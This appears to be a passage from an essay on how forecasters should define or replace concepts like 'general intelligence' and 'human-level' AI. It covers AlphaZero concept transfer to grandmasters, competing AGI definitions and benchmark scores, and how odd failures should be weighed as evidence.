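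Researchers could also translate a model's internal activity directly into ordinary text, without new words. If these translations become reliable, keeping or narrowing our words will usually be the better choice. However, a translator that can only write English will produce English even when no English word fits, so a fluent translation doesn't prove that the concept is familiar. Researchers could help check a translation with the replacement test from the neologism study, by putting the translation into a request and seeing whether the model behaves as it does when the original activity is present.

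### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

The best evidence that a machine can have concepts people lack comes from AlphaZero, which didn't learn from people. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for such concepts in the system and taught them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

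They treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity. When AlphaZero considers a position, it settles on one line of play and rejects others. The researchers searched for a direction v that was simple, in the sense of having few nonzero parts, and along which the chosen line always scored at least as high as a rejected one:

v · (activity on the chosen line) ≥ v · (activity on the rejected line), at every move

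They then kept only concepts that were teachable and new. To test whether a concept was teachable, they trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it and checked whether it then chose better moves in other such positions. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They counted a concept as new if patterns from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct it better than patterns from human games could. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

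The grandmasters first solved puzzles based on the remaining concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. They solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterwards. All four improved, one from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12 and another from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

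In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good central square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the opponent's king, and only then retreated to that square. This allowed it to give up its queen later for a bishop and a knight, which breaks a rule of thumb about the value of the pieces. Players already knew about provoking weaknesses, but not this combination of ideas. One grandmaster called a plan from another puzzle for the same concept "not natural".

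Schut and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept because its sample was small. They note that the puzzles varied in difficulty, and that the lesson may simply have encouraged the players to look for strange moves. A control group of grandmasters who studied equally strange moves unrelated to the concepts would have helped test that explanation.

The grandmasters learned from examples, without being given a new word or told which concept a puzzle illustrated. This suggests that a forecaster who wants to replace a concept should collect examples of the behaviour first and name it later. It also suggests that replacement is most likely to be necessary for systems that learned mainly from their own experience. A language model learned most of its concepts from human text, so the familiar word is a better starting point for it.

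### "Human-level" and the idea of a single scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that there is no scale running from narrow AI through general AI to superintelligence on which "human-level" could mark a point. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a variety of environments, there is no correct way to list and weight all the possible goals and environments, so two equally reasonable models could give the same system very different scores.

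They also ask why people should be the standard. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, and people are poor at abstract logic and can't hold much in working memory. IQ tests don't help, because high scores go with other abilities only in humans, if at all. Language models already score above the human average on these tests, but this hasn't settled whether they are generally intelligent.

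Chilson and Schwitzgebel propose two other terms, *familiar intelligence* for intelligence that resembles ours and *strange intelligence* for intelligence with a different pattern of strengths and failures. A system is *outwardly* familiar if it acts like us on tasks that need intelligence, and *inwardly* familiar if it does so by the same mechanisms. The Claude model that added 36 and 59 correctly along two unusual paths was outwardly familiar and inwardly strange. This distinction helps forecasters because outward familiarity supports predictions about situations like those already tested, whereas inward familiarity would also support predictions about new ones.

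They also call AI the strangest intelligence we have met, stranger than an octopus, because its structure, environment and goals differ so much from those of any animal. This is plausible for AI's inner workings but less convincing for the outward behaviour of language models, which, unlike an octopus, can discuss a divorce or a tax return.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite approach and defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It bases its test on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which sorts human mental abilities into groups using more than a century of test results. The test covers ten areas, each worth 10 points out of 100, and leaves out physical skills.

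| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning on new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving memories accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

These scores are old. In August 2026 the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models. The battery also can't measure some of the progress since GPT-5, which already had full marks in mathematics. A model that could prove the Riemann hypothesis would get the same 10 points.

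GPT-5's total depends heavily on weighting the ten areas equally. It would score 74 if knowledge, reading and mathematics counted for 20 points each and the other seven areas shared the remaining 40, but 44 if the three kinds of memory counted for 20 each instead. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that can't retain anything new between sessions can be generally intelligent, whatever its total. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) reads the standard strictly, as requiring parity across the whole profile, and concludes that the 2025 systems fail it.

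GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 in every area, so it ranks higher however the areas are weighted. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection matters when the ranking depends on the weights because each side is better at something, as in nearly every comparison between AI and people.

The battery is therefore most useful as a profile. If it is used as a threshold, forecasters with identical beliefs can give very different answers depending on how many areas they require. Suppose a forecaster thinks a future system has a 90% chance of matching an educated adult in each of the ten areas, independently. The chance of a match in all ten is 0.9^10, or 35%, but the chance of a match in at least eight is 93%. Performance across the areas would probably be correlated, which would narrow the difference, but a reader still couldn't interpret "human-level by then" without knowing which rule the forecaster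 used.

### Whether to replace "general intelligence"

Goldfeder and colleagues want to drop the term AGI. They point out that Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, plays badly compared with ordinary chess software. In their view, people seem general only because we can't see our blind spots. They propose the term *Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* for a system that can adapt to exceed people at any task people can do, and to do useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills.

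Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk object that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say a human brain is general because it could learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Most of this disagreement is about the word "general", since each side could accept the other's description of what brains can do with the resources the other assumes.

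The replacement keeps some of the old concept's problems. It still uses humans as the standard, in the phrase "any task humans can do", and Goldfeder and colleagues leave open what makes a task useful. Learning speed also depends on which tasks someone chooses to measure.

ARC-AGI-3, a test close to their measure, also shows that a claim about learning speed has to specify the software around the model. The test puts an AI agent into an unfamiliar game without instructions and measures how efficiently it works out what to do. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 99.9% and used 51.7% fewer actions per level than human solvers, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. But it scored 62.7% in the standard setup. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* attributes the higher score to a setup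 that let the model keep its reasoning from one move to the next.

The release also showed what happens when people keep the term without saying what they mean by it. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that "AGI has arrived". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus answered that he had offered no evidence and no definitions, according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. Whether Huang was right depends on the definition:

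| Definition of AGI | Evidence from 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI's charter: highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work | Not shown; Astra scored 59.3% on a test of realistic office tasks, as Business Standard reports |
| Forrester: software that pursues goals across fields by learning skills, collaborating and building tools | Just met at the lowest of four stages, in Forrester's judgment |
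| Hendrycks and colleagues: the abilities of a well-educated adult | No 2026 model on the project's website as of August |

According to Todd's *Do we already have AGI?*, Google DeepMind's definition compares AI with people skilled at each task, because employers don't hire at random. A system is "competent AGI" if it beats half of these people across a wide range of non-physical tasks, and "expert AGI" if it beats 90%.

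For a forecast, it seems best to narrow "general intelligence" and replace "human-level". "General" still distinguishes a chess program from a system that can write software, translate and do mathematics, as long as the forecaster treats it as a matter of degree and names the goals and environments. The term "jagged AGI", which Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story* attributes to the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, is a good start, but it doesn't specify where the gaps are. A forecaster can replace "human-level" with a task, a comparison group and a setup, such as "translates contracts better than the median professional translator, with access to a dictionary and its own notes".

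### How a wrong choice reveals itself

Someone who keeps a concept that doesn't fit may conclude far too much from a single strange result. Chilson and Schwitzgebel discuss images altered so slightly that people see no difference, though an image-recognition program mislabels them. Critics have taken these errors to mean that such programs understand nothing, but later experiments found that the programs were responding consistently to features in the images that people can't see. People fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that we lack general intelligence. A single odd failure is decisive only if intelligence lies on one scale, so that a system that fails at something easy must be weak at everything harder.

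Odd failures can still be evidence, depending on how people find them. Suppose a broadly able but strange system fails 5% of tasks that people find easy, and a narrow system fails 40%. If critics try thousands of tasks and publish one failure, it shows almost nothing, because they would have found one in either system. If they choose 20 tasks at random, the able system has a 38% chance of failing exactly one and the narrow system has a 0.05% chance, so that result favours broad ability by nearly 800 to 1.

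Anyone who takes a high score on an IQ test or on ARC-AGI-3 as proof of general ability makes the mistake Hofstadter made with chess, assuming that success at one task implies the other abilities. ARC Prize, which runs ARC-AGI-3, says that even a near-perfect score doesn't prove general intelligence, because the test's environments are closed and follow fixed rules.

When a concept has become too narrow, its list of exceptions grows with every result. If a forecaster says that an agent "wants" to finish its tasks, then excludes long tasks, then tasks with unclear instructions, and then tasks that someone interrupts, the word no longer predicts much. The forecaster should either return to the ordinary meaning and accept that the prediction was wrong, or collect examples and look for a better concept.

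Replacing a concept is unnecessary when an existing phrase works just as well. In the neologism study, people didn't need the new word wherever a plain English description changed the model's behaviour as much. Forecasters can run a similar check without access to a model's internals. They can give one group the new term with examples and another group a short description in ordinary words, then ask both to predict what the system will do in new cases. If both groups predict equally well, the description is enough.
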